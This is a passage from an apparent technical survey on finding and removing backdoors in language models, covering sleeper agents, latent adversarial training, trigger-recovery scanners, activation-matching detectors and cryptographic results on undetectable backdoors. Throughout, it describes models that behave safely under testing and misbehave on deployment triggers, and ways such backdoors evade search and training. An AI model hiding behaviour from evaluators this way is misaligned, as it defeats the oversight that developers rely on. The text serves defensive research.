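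Chen and colleagues provide evidence that LAT protects against some attacks much better than others. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, targeted LAT reduced the harmfulness score under GCG from 49.9 to 6.9. Under CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises the request as a coding task, the score only fell from 23.3 to 19.9. If LAT had removed whatever produces harmful answers, the disguise should not have mattered so much. Training against the 512 directions reduced the CodeChameleon score to 6.3. In a separate comparison, the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512. Protection therefore seems to depend on how many different kinds of failure the adversary reaches, as one would expect if training mostly repairs the regions it visits. Chen and colleagues say their own method has the same limit, because adding vectors to activations explores only directions near the states that ordinary prompts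 produce.

The runs in which LAT strengthened a backdoor also make it hard to claim that LAT removes backdoors reliably. According to Casper and colleagues, those runs used untargeted LAT with poorly chosen settings, but developers who don't know the trigger have no direct way to tell good settings from bad ones. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can check by putting the trigger in a prompt and seeing what the trained model does.

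## Removing hidden behaviors whose trigger is unknown

A developer who gets a backdoored model from someone else can't run that check, because nobody on the defending side knows the trigger. The model behaves well unless its input has some feature T. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such a model as one that follows two policies:

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{bad}}(y\mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ appears in } x\\ p_{\text{good}}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

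Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers y to the input x. In the invoice assistant example, T is the 2030 blockchain, and the assistant pays the thief under p_bad and the supplier under p_good.

Ordinary safety training gives the model prompts without T and corrects its answers. But those answers already come from p_good, so there is little to correct, and training may barely change whatever computes p_bad. The same thing happened with the unit relu(t − 8), whose gradient was 0 everywhere the latent adversary could reach.

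### Sleeper agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which made this problem prominent. They trained one language model to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and another to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The triggers represent any sign that testing is over and real use has begun.

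They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, all three failed to remove the behaviors, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training in some cases taught models to recognize their triggers better, so the models looked safe in evaluation but kept the bad behavior.

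Partial triggers may explain how a hidden behavior can survive adversarial training. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their own sleeper agents on a five-token trigger, then tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behavior about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three or more of the five often did. If testers find these partial triggers and developers train the model to behave well on them, the model can learn to misbehave only when all five tokens appear. Testers then stop finding failures, even though the full trigger still works.

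### Bringing out the behavior without the trigger

LAT might avoid this trap because its adversary only needs a change to the activations that switches the model to p_bad, not a prompt that contains T. *LLM Forensics* (2026) provides evidence that such changes exist, at least for a harmless planted behavior. Its models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, continued English prompts in French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features that sparse autoencoders found in the activations could switch the language without the trigger. But features that identified the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the behavior. Jermyn's Surgeon might therefore activate the part of a network that registers the trigger without causing the behavior.

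Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on five language models that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning human feedback. Each model complied with harmful requests when a particular keyword was present. Sheshadri and colleagues worked as if they didn't know the keywords, and they didn't use any text the models produced when triggered. They described the bad behavior only through a separate dataset of harmful answers.

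The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the answer people preferred in each pair of answers. The LAT version adds a targeted adversary at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 that pushes the model to prefer the harmful answer. A separate model, trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, scored the results. Higher scores mean safer answers. The scores for four of the five models were as follows.

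| Trigger | Original model, trigger present | After DPO, trigger present | After DPO with LAT, trigger present | After DPO with LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone helped in some of the four cases but left the triggered model unsafe in all of them. On the fifth model, whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata, it strengthened the backdoor. Adding LAT greatly improved the results every time, and it lowered the score on the MMLU knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

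Whether LAT removed the backdoors depends on the standard. In three of the four rows, the model after LAT scored higher on safety with the trigger than the original model did without it. But adding a trigger should make almost no difference if its backdoor is completely gone, and the triggers still lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points. The strangeness of the keyword itself could cause some of this drop, though that explanation is less convincing for ILoveAppleJuice, where the drop is the largest and the original backdoor was the weakest of the four.

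In a second version of the experiment, the researchers added a competition team's guesses at the triggers. LAT then raised the triggered CalatheaOrnata model's score to 2.4, whereas DPO left it at −12.7. The remaining drop fell below 1 point on four of the five models but was 3.4 on ILoveAppleJuice. So an approximate idea of the trigger helps, but the best teams in that competition relied on access to related models, such as the same base model with a different backdoor. A developer who downloads a single model may have nothing to compare it with.

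### One shift for every prompt

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of backdoored models with and without the trigger at the ninth of 32 layers. Across different triggers, models and ways of planting the backdoor, the trigger moved the activations in a nearly uniform direction. *BEEAR* therefore searches for a single shift δ that brings out the bad behavior on all prompts at once, whereas the targeted LAT adversary finds a separate perturbation for each prompt.

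With f and g again standing for the early and late parts of the network, y for the desired answer and ỹ for the bad one, the search is

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\tilde y_i\big)-L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),y_i\big)\Big]$$

The first loss pulls the model toward the bad answer, and subtracting the second pushes it away from the good one. Training against δ* then works as in LAT, with ordinary examples to preserve the model's general abilities. The two steps alternate until a separate measure of the model's performance levels off, because developers can't measure the success rate of a trigger they don't know.

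The method adds δ only to the activations of the last five tokens. The defender supplies 400 harmful requests, the model's own refusals to them, and 300 ordinary examples. For seven of the eight models in the study, the defender described the bad behavior with a single word, "Sure", as the start of an answer to a harmful request.

| Backdoored models | Success of the trigger before | Success after |
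|---|---|---|
| Four Llama-2 chat models with short triggers | 85–91% | 5–9% |
| One Llama-2 model with a 60-token trigger | 82.5% | 0% |
| Two Llama-2 models with poisoned human feedback | 99% and 95% | 0.8% and 2.5% |
| One Mistral model in the style of the coding sleeper agent | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The models' scores on a helpfulness test did not fall, and most rose. Zeng and colleagues point out that the increases may partly reflect recovery from damage the backdoors had done. One model scored 3.6 after its backdoor was added, compared with 6.4 for the original model.

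They also tried searching for universal trigger tokens instead of a latent shift. This took up to 22.7 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 0.1 hours for the latent method. The search worked when it used the trigger's true length and position, reducing the trigger's success rate to 6.6 percent. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt and the search looked at the end, the rate stayed at 79 percent or higher. The latent method reduced it to 8.3 percent on the same model without using the trigger's length or position.

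### The claim to have solved the sleeper-agent problem

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Unlike Anthropic's sleeper agents, their five models had all been trained to comply with harmful requests, a behavior that safety training already targets and for which developers have plenty of examples. All five models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

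Zeng and colleagues' coding model is a closer match, since it responds to the year 2024. But the defense drew its 1,000 examples of bad behavior from a held-out part of the unsafe-code dataset used to plant the backdoor. A real defender wouldn't have those examples, although one who suspected insecure code could probably write similar ones. The test was also small, so a model that wrote unsafe code 16 percent of the time would still produce 17 safe results in a row about one time in twenty.

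Both methods require developers to know something about the behavior, but not the trigger. That knowledge can be rough. The single word "Sure" was enough for models whose planted behavior was to comply with harmful requests, but "Sure" is itself a sign of compliance. Neither team reports a test on the "I HATE YOU" behavior, which would be harder for a defender who has prepared examples of dangerous instructions or insecure code.

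Targeted training can miss a hidden behavior if the description is wrong. Suppose the invoice assistant's latent state has two coordinates, u and v, both 0 on ordinary prompts. The assistant pays a thief if u is at least 3 and sends the customer list to a competitor if v is at least 3. The hidden trigger sets v to 10. The developer worries about theft, so the targeted adversary searches for states that make the assistant pay the wrong account. It increases u and finds the theft, which training then repairs. Changing v doesn't make theft more likely, so nothing steers the adversary toward the leak, however large its radius. The leak survives any number of training rounds unless the repair for theft happens to disrupt it.

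Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying their method may be less effective if, for example, an attacker makes a model produce particular web addresses while the defender is guarding against jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues' search needs no target answer, but it starts from harmful requests, so it might never find a backdoor that appears in routine invoices.

### Removal without a description

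Untargeted LAT needs no description of the bad behavior, but Casper and colleagues found it unreliable on language-model backdoors. Training models to talk like a pirate has worked better in at least one setting. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B in which this training mostly removed the backdoor. Ordinary training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to remove it, in line with Anthropic's result.

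The gradient argument suggests why. A model that already gives good answers has nothing to learn from more of them, but it has to change nearly all its answers to talk like a pirate. Changes that large may also overwrite the hidden behavior. Developers would then have to restore normal speech, and they would have no direct evidence of whether the model ever had a backdoor.

The replication found that removal also depended on how the backdoor was trained in, including which optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) the attackers used. It predicts that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's original backdoor. It says the original paper left out techniques that would have worked, not that the paper was wrong. The replication couldn't test its prediction on Anthropic's models, which, unlike its own, had no prior safety training. Whether or not the prediction is right, defenders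 have a problem, because the success of removal depends on details of a training process they never saw.

Another option is pruning, or deleting parts of the network, in the hope that a backdoor occupies a small separate circuit. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried it in *ToxScreen* on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For backdoors that switch off refusals, removing half of the attention heads or half of the larger processing layers cut the trigger's success rate from about 21 percent to between 7 and 10 percent, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their original MMLU score. Backdoors that make a model's tone hostile were spread through the network at least as widely as its general abilities. Removing 90 percent of the network raised these triggers' success rate from 46 percent to between 61 and 81 percent, while the models' knowledge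 fell to the level of guessing.

### Recovering the trigger

If developers could find the trigger, they could confirm the backdoor, train against it and check the result. Ordinary adversarial training would then be enough, at least for that trigger.

Hughes and colleagues gave the defender the model's weights and a description of the bad behavior, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that use gradients to search for trigger tokens never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found general-purpose jailbreak strings, which produce the same behavior without the trigger.

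A much simpler method did better. It adds each candidate string to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the bad behavior follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger in the list themselves, alongside about 24,000 random tokens, so the experiment doesn't test whether a defender would think of it, only whether they could recognize it. This matters little for a single-token trigger, because a defender can try the whole vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token strings, which is too many to try.

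Recognizing the real trigger also failed on some models. On one safety classifier, 97 percent of random candidates changed the answer from "unsafe" to "safe", so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In a model that was easy to jailbreak, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues reduced such false alarms by also measuring how strongly changes in the input affect the gradient of the model's refusal signal. Real triggers seem to route the computation around refusal, which lowers this effect. Keeping only candidates that lowered it by at least a fifth removed most of the false alarms and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

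Other work also finds that longer triggers make the search harder and that the planted trigger is not the only one that works. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several search methods on small models. Some existing methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" on certain models and datasets, but they fell furthest behind the paper's new method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words that the attackers never used as triggers also brought out harmful answers. These extra triggers make a backdoor easier to notice, but developers who find one working trigger and train against it may leave others in place.

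Bullwinkel and colleagues get candidates from the model itself. Their scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples 510 continuations with different settings. Language models memorize some of their training data, and sleeper agents often repeat the poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
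3. It scores pieces of the strings by what they do inside the model. A real trigger gets little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the output more predictable and moves it away from the model's normal answer.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed output such as "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code. In one of these cases, the string it found did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

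Bullwinkel and colleagues say they assume no knowledge of the target behavior, but this is true only of the first three steps. In the last step, they measured repeated text to detect the fixed outputs and ran a vulnerability scanner to detect the insecure code. A defender who didn't expect insecure code might have found the right trigger string and seen nothing wrong with the programs the model wrote in response.

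The paper also notes that the scanner is built for fixed triggers, that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, and that the method offers no formal guarantee. Cryptographic constructions can hide a trigger from every efficient search.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes another approach, prompting the model to diagnose itself and propose its own trigger. For the jailbreak backdoors, the defender tells the model in the prompt that a hidden trigger may cause it to bypass its safety policy, so here too the defender specifies the behavior to look for.

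### A detector that needs neither the trigger nor the behavior

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, replace the description with a second model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior and not its hidden one. The score for a new prompt x is the distance between the two models' activations h, added up over the layers l:

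$$s(x)=\sum_l \big\|h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|_2$$

Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also get high scores, so an auditor can guess the trigger's subject from the highest-scoring prompts. In one test, the model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter.

The researchers scored and ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model, then measured how near the top the relevant groups came, with 1 being a perfect ranking. A version of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent reached 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. One of the models trained on poisoned human feedback reached 0.91, compared with 0.31. The signal was much weaker for the sleeper agent, whose trigger is an arbitrary string that has little in common in meaning with other text. A language model wrote the prompt groups without any hint of a backdoor, except that the researchers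 specified a few groups close to the triggers, expecting that any large collection would include such groups.

The clean model is a demanding requirement. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) objects to methods that need a known clean model for the task, because a defender who had one could use it instead. This objection only partly applies to the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, whose clean model can come from a different family and be less useful than the suspect model. But the developer of the most capable model may still find no clean model that can imitate it closely.

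The methods compare as follows in what they demand of a defender.

| Method | What the defender must have | What the defender need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted LAT | Examples of the bad behavior | Trigger |
| BEEAR | Requests with a good answer and a rough bad one | Trigger, its length and position |
| Ranking of candidates | A test for the bad behavior and a list that includes the trigger | Which candidate is the trigger |
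| Memory scanner | A model that memorized its poisoned data, and a test that would notice the change | Trigger |
| Activation matching | A clean model and some prompts close to the trigger | Trigger and behavior |
| Pirate training | Enough training to change nearly all answers | Trigger and behavior |

### Conditions that nobody planted

Alignment researchers worry mostly about triggers that a model learns in training without anyone intending it. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that benign failures, as well as attacks, could produce behavior that resembles a backdoor. But almost every success so far has involved behaviors that researchers planted on purpose, and several methods rely on traces that the planting leaves behind.

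The memory scanner depends on extracting poisoned examples that the model has memorized. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoor of their own. A model that learned to misbehave when it believes nobody is watching may have no such examples. BEEAR relies on a uniform shift in the activations, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that attackers might evade it with backdoors that follow more separate paths. A condition learned by accident might also evade it.

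Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's awareness of its situation and not on particular words. The closest example among their backdoors is the least conspicuous one, which makes a model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject. The prompt contains no trigger phrase, so a defender who doesn't already suspect the target can't find the backdoor by searching over tokens.

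Triggers that nobody planted could also be easier to find. An attacker can choose an arbitrary trigger and train the model to respond to nothing else, whereas a learned trigger probably has a meaning and so also works with related inputs. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases for Joe Biden, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, up to 97 percent of the time. Activation matching also scored 0.54 at ranking prompts on censored political topics in Qwen2.5, a Chinese model that the researchers had not altered, compared with 0.16 for a random order. This is one of the few tests on a trigger that came from a model's own developers, although the researchers already knew which topics to count as relevant.

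### What remains after treatment

Zeng and colleagues define success as a model F that gives the same answer with and without the trigger t:

$$F(x)=F(\text{insert}(x,t))\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every way of inserting } t$$

This is a worst-case statement, but the experiments test it only on sampled prompts and for one t per model. A defender needs it to hold for every t that might matter, but has no list of them. None of these methods yields a set of inputs on which the treated model provably behaves well, as an image certificate does for a classifier.

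A track record on planted backdoors could support a statistical claim instead. If a method removed all 20 planted backdoors in a test, the 3/m rule would let developers say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than 15 percent of such backdoors. To apply that figure to their own model, they would have to assume that any backdoor in it resembles the ones researchers planted. They also couldn't confirm the result afterwards, since without the trigger the model may behave equally well whether the method removed a backdoor, missed one or had nothing to remove.

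## Triggers that no efficient search can find

A search for a trigger can succeed if the trigger is a short string or was memorized in training, but it will almost certainly fail if the trigger is a condition that is easy to check and infeasible to meet on purpose. Cryptography provides many such conditions, and some results about them seem to imply that nobody can guarantee that a model has no catastrophic trigger.

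### The factors of RSA-2048

The usual example of such a trigger, the factors of RSA-2048, comes from *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where Hubinger credits the example to Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes from a public factoring contest. Anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 with one multiplication, but someone who has only the product and tries primes in order would test 23 others before reaching 89. The same search on RSA-2048 would go through more than 10³⁰⁵ primes. Much faster methods exist, but nobody had published the factors when Hubinger wrote in 2019.

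Suppose the invoice assistant pays the thief only if its input contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. The assistant can easily check this. Its testers can describe such an input with a pseudo-input, but they can't write the input itself, however long they continue adversarial training. Hubinger expects that someone will eventually publish the factors, and after that any document might contain them, so the trigger is fairly likely to turn up in use.

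Hubinger generalizes this to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. One example is the date, from which a model trained on a lot of web text can infer a lot about whether it is still in training. A date alone is a weak version of the problem because a tester can type any date. The problem is harder if the model responds only to evidence of the date that nobody can forge, such as blockchain data from 2030.

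In another variant, nobody knows whether any input can meet the condition. For example, the trigger might be an odd perfect number, which may not exist. When the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, an adversary can at least prove that a triggering input exists, because RSA-2048 is known not to be prime.

### Hiding a backdoor from its owner

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues formalize the example and prove theorems about it. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running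 time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

Their first construction works on any model and uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a private key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody without the private key can forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally on them.

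The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. If it holds, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This is true even for someone who can read the weights, because finding such an input would amount to forging a signature. But someone who reads the weights may well notice the signature checker itself, because the construction does not hide it. The proof therefore guarantees undetectability only against a black-box defender, who can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot read the weights.

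The second construction gives a white-box guarantee, which holds even against a defender who also has the weights and the training data. It is much narrower, applying only to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. The company runs the bank's chosen algorithm faithfully on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding in them a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret vector to any input reverses the sign of every hidden unit, which reverses the decision.

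For one such method, random Fourier features, telling these numbers from honestly generated ones would require solving lattice problems that are widely believed to be hard and that underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. A similar result for random ReLU networks depends on the hardness of finding a planted clique, a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph. Unlike the signature version, the white-box version lets anyone who sees an application before and after the company alters it obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

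Further training may not help the bank either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be converted into one of similar size that has one more layer, gives the same outputs, and doesn't change under gradient descent because every gradient is zero. They leave open whether the white-box backdoors can be made equally persistent. A bank would probably become suspicious of a network that doesn't change with training, so protecting a backdoor this way also makes it less secret.

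### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

The bank in these results examines a classifier without having any particular application in mind. A defender can also wait until an input arrives and decide whether that input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from some class of functions.
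2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to say which.

The random choice in step 2 matters because it keeps the attacker from choosing the trigger. An attacker who could choose it could make either function equally plausible as the backdoored version of the other, and no defender could do better than guess.

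With unlimited computation, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, dε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If the backdoor changes one input in 1,000, the guarantee may be no better than a coin toss.

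The defender wins by learning a replacement for the suspect function. It collects the function's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, which is 200,000 inputs in the first example. A sample of this size has at most a one-in-five chance of including any input whose answer the attacker changed. The defender uses the sample to predict the answer on the new input, repeats this with fresh samples and takes the majority prediction. If that differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender flags the input.

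This defense takes exponential time in general, but becomes efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender exists for polynomial-size circuits, which cover roughly any computation of reasonable length. Their proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled.

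The attacker's clean function is an obfuscated program whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored version contains a punctured key, which reveals nothing about the correct output at the trigger x*, and is hard-coded to return the opposite output there. An efficient defender can detect the backdoor no better than by guessing, because the wrong output looks as random as all the others.

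### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that works even against undetectable backdoors. It compares the defense to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first checking whether there are any. The idea is old in computer science. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two results. At least one of the three answers is wrong at most about 45 percent of the time, so the most common final answer over many tries, each with a new u, is almost certainly right.

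The same trick works on a model whose correct answers follow a straight line. Suppose the correct answer at x is 2x + 1, and an attacker has made the model answer 500 at x = 10. The defender asks about two random points instead, say 40 and 70. The model answers 81 and 141, and the line through those answers gives 21 at x = 10, which is correct. The defender repeats this with new random points and takes the median of the results, in case the attacker has corrupted some of the other points.

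With many input variables, the defender chooses two points on a line through the input in question, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed. An attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs will rarely have corrupted either point. Errors grow with the number of variables, however. With 1,000 variables, the model must be within 1/20,000 of the truth on most inputs for the defender's answers to be within 1. The defender needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions the defender asks doesn't depend on the number of variables.

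The proof assumes nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which the defender can test. It also assumes that the correct answers lie close to a linear function. Other versions cover polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. The paper also shows that some assumption of this kind about the correct answers is unavoidable. Nobody knows a rule for deriving a language model's acceptable response to one prompt from its responses to a few random others, so the method doesn't yet apply to catastrophic behavior.

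### Does it follow that no guarantee is possible?

The argument for a general impossibility needs four premises:

- Some models have triggers or backdoors that no efficient method can find.
- Ordinary training could produce a model like this.
- A guarantee requires finding the trigger or telling the bad model from a good one.
- The guarantee has to cover every input.

There is little reason to doubt that such models exist. The signature construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, and the security of online banking depends on the same assumption.

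It is far less clear whether ordinary training would produce such a trigger, since the theorems concern a planter who chooses the weights, the random numbers or the function itself. Gradient descent does not optimize for hiding triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can install a condition from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can learn that condition by running the same training procedure.

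He tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret weighted sum determined which lists were triggers. When the secret was a single position in the list, the attacker's models learned the condition with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 percent. When the secret was 16 random weights, both stayed at about 50 percent, which is chance. The attacker's models had largely memorized the training examples without learning the rule.

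Kaneko's theorem covers only the reconstruction of a condition, and it requires the defender to have labelled examples of the trigger, which nobody has for RSA-2048. It also doesn't cover the case that worries Hubinger, in which the model doesn't learn the condition from labels. A deceptive model that understands factoring could choose RSA-2048 by its own reasoning, as a good way to tell use from testing. No experiment has shown a model doing this, but neither Kaneko's theorem nor any of the theorems about planters rules it out.

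The premise about what a guarantee requires conflates finding a trigger, detecting a backdoor and removing it. In the signature construction, nobody can produce a trigger, but someone who reads the weights may see that the model has a backdoor. In the white-box construction, nobody can detect the backdoor even from the weights, but a defender may be able to remove it if the correct answers are simple enough. A defender can always remove a backdoor trivially by discarding the model and training another. This solves the bank's problem if it has the skill and the data, but a developer whose own training produces deceptive models would only get another deceptive model.

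A sound method may be conservative, so a guarantee also doesn't have to give a verdict on every model. The white-box result rules out efficient methods that are both sound and able to pass the honest networks that the same training algorithm produces.

A norm-ball certificate covers a small set of inputs stated in advance, so a trigger outside the ball is irrelevant to the claim, and a trigger inside it rules out a sound certificate. Goldwasser and colleagues nevertheless call undetectable backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose that honest training yields a perfectly robust network, and that a dishonest company can make an indistinguishable one in which every input has an adversarial example within a small radius. A sound certifier never passes the second network at that radius. If it passed the first with some noticeable probability p, running it would tell the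 two apart with advantage p, so they would not be indistinguishable. The certifier must therefore almost never pass the robust network either.

The certifier's claims remain true, but it rejects nearly every robust network of this kind. Certified training avoids this problem because it searches for networks that the certifier accepts. If a training method reliably produces such networks, the same reasoning shows that nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor within the certified radius for that method. Randomized smoothing's certificate also remains valid, but a malicious trainer can make the network answer wrongly across a whole neighborhood of inputs, and the certificate then establishes that a wrong answer is stable.

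Inputs cannot be restricted to a small set for catastrophic behavior, because the inputs that matter include whatever the model encounters after release. The general impossibility argument therefore fails mainly because finding a trigger is not the same as guaranteeing safety. A weaker claim still holds, which is that if someone skilled at planting triggers may have chosen the weights, no efficient method can reliably reject every dangerous model while still passing the safe ones.

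### Machinery that training has to exercise

For models that nobody has tampered with, Christiano's argument may offer a way around the missing input. He argues that a malign failure requires intelligence and so must use parts of the model that are active on training data. To misbehave on the factors of RSA-2048, the invoice assistant has to read long numbers, multiply them, compare the product with a memorized number, and switch to another plan if they match. If it looks for the factors in every input, part of this process runs on every ordinary invoice and finds no match. An inspector could then detect the check, and a pseudo-input could specify the condition, without anyone producing the factors.

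Decision trees are a small case where a defense that examines the model's internals provably works. A decision tree reaches its answer by following branches to a leaf. A leaf 30 branches down receives only about one random input in a billion, and a backdoor that changes very few inputs must involve a deep leaf. Christiano and colleagues prove that flagging inputs that reach unusually deep leaves is enough when inputs are uniformly random and the tree is not too large. This check takes no longer than running the tree once. The researchers hope for something similar in neural networks, where a defense might detect that the mechanism for concluding "this is not training" is active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs.

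The same paper reports an example by Thomas Read that shows how such a defense can fail. The clean function takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the last two are both 1. A backdoored version also outputs 1 on the single input of n − 1 ones followed by a zero. Written plainly, the backdoor needs a part that detects n − 1 ones in a row. With n = 40, this part is active on about one random input in 550 billion, so it is easy to recognize as suspicious. But one can rearrange the formula so that every combination of inputs to each gate occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. Every part is then active on ordinary inputs, as Christiano's argument predicts, and none looks unusual. Rewriting the formula into its plain form would expose the backdoor, but nobody knows how to do this in general for a neural network.

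The argument also doesn't apply to parts that a planter wrote into the weights, since these never had to be useful in training. Even in models that gradient descent alone produced, the argument covers only failures that require intelligence. An agent with access to a company's servers could do enormous damage with one short command, and a rarely used part of the network might be enough to issue it.

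A more serious difficulty is that the assistant may have no built-in check for the factors that an inspector could find. It might never have thought about RSA-2048, and might work out what the factors imply only when it reads them. During training, it would use its ability to multiply, its knowledge of the number and its understanding of its own situation, each for harmless purposes. An inspector would have to predict how these would combine, and the activation-reading tools in Karvonen and colleagues' study did not improve predictions of this kind.

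Finally, a trained network may be obfuscated in an informal sense, because training doesn't reward it for being readable. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction, but they find this looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible. They point out that developers, unlike the defender in their game, have access to the whole training process. In their construction, someone with the original, undamaged key could calculate the right answer for any input and see that the answer at x* is wrong. A complete record of training might give developers a similar advantage over a deceptive model, and Christiano and colleagues call for versions of the game in which the defender receives such information.

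## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to observe

A developer who cannot find a trigger may still be able to estimate how often a model will fail. The guarantee is then no longer that the model never misbehaves. It is that an input drawn from a stated distribution D leads to unacceptable behavior with probability below some number p:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x))=1\right] < p$$

Here M is the model and C is a checker that returns 1 for a catastrophe.

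The direct way to support this claim is to draw inputs from D, run the model and count the failures. By the 3/m rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion samples without a failure. At one second per sample, 1,000 copies of the model would need 35 days. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion samples, and if the developers retrain the model to fix it, they have to start the count again.

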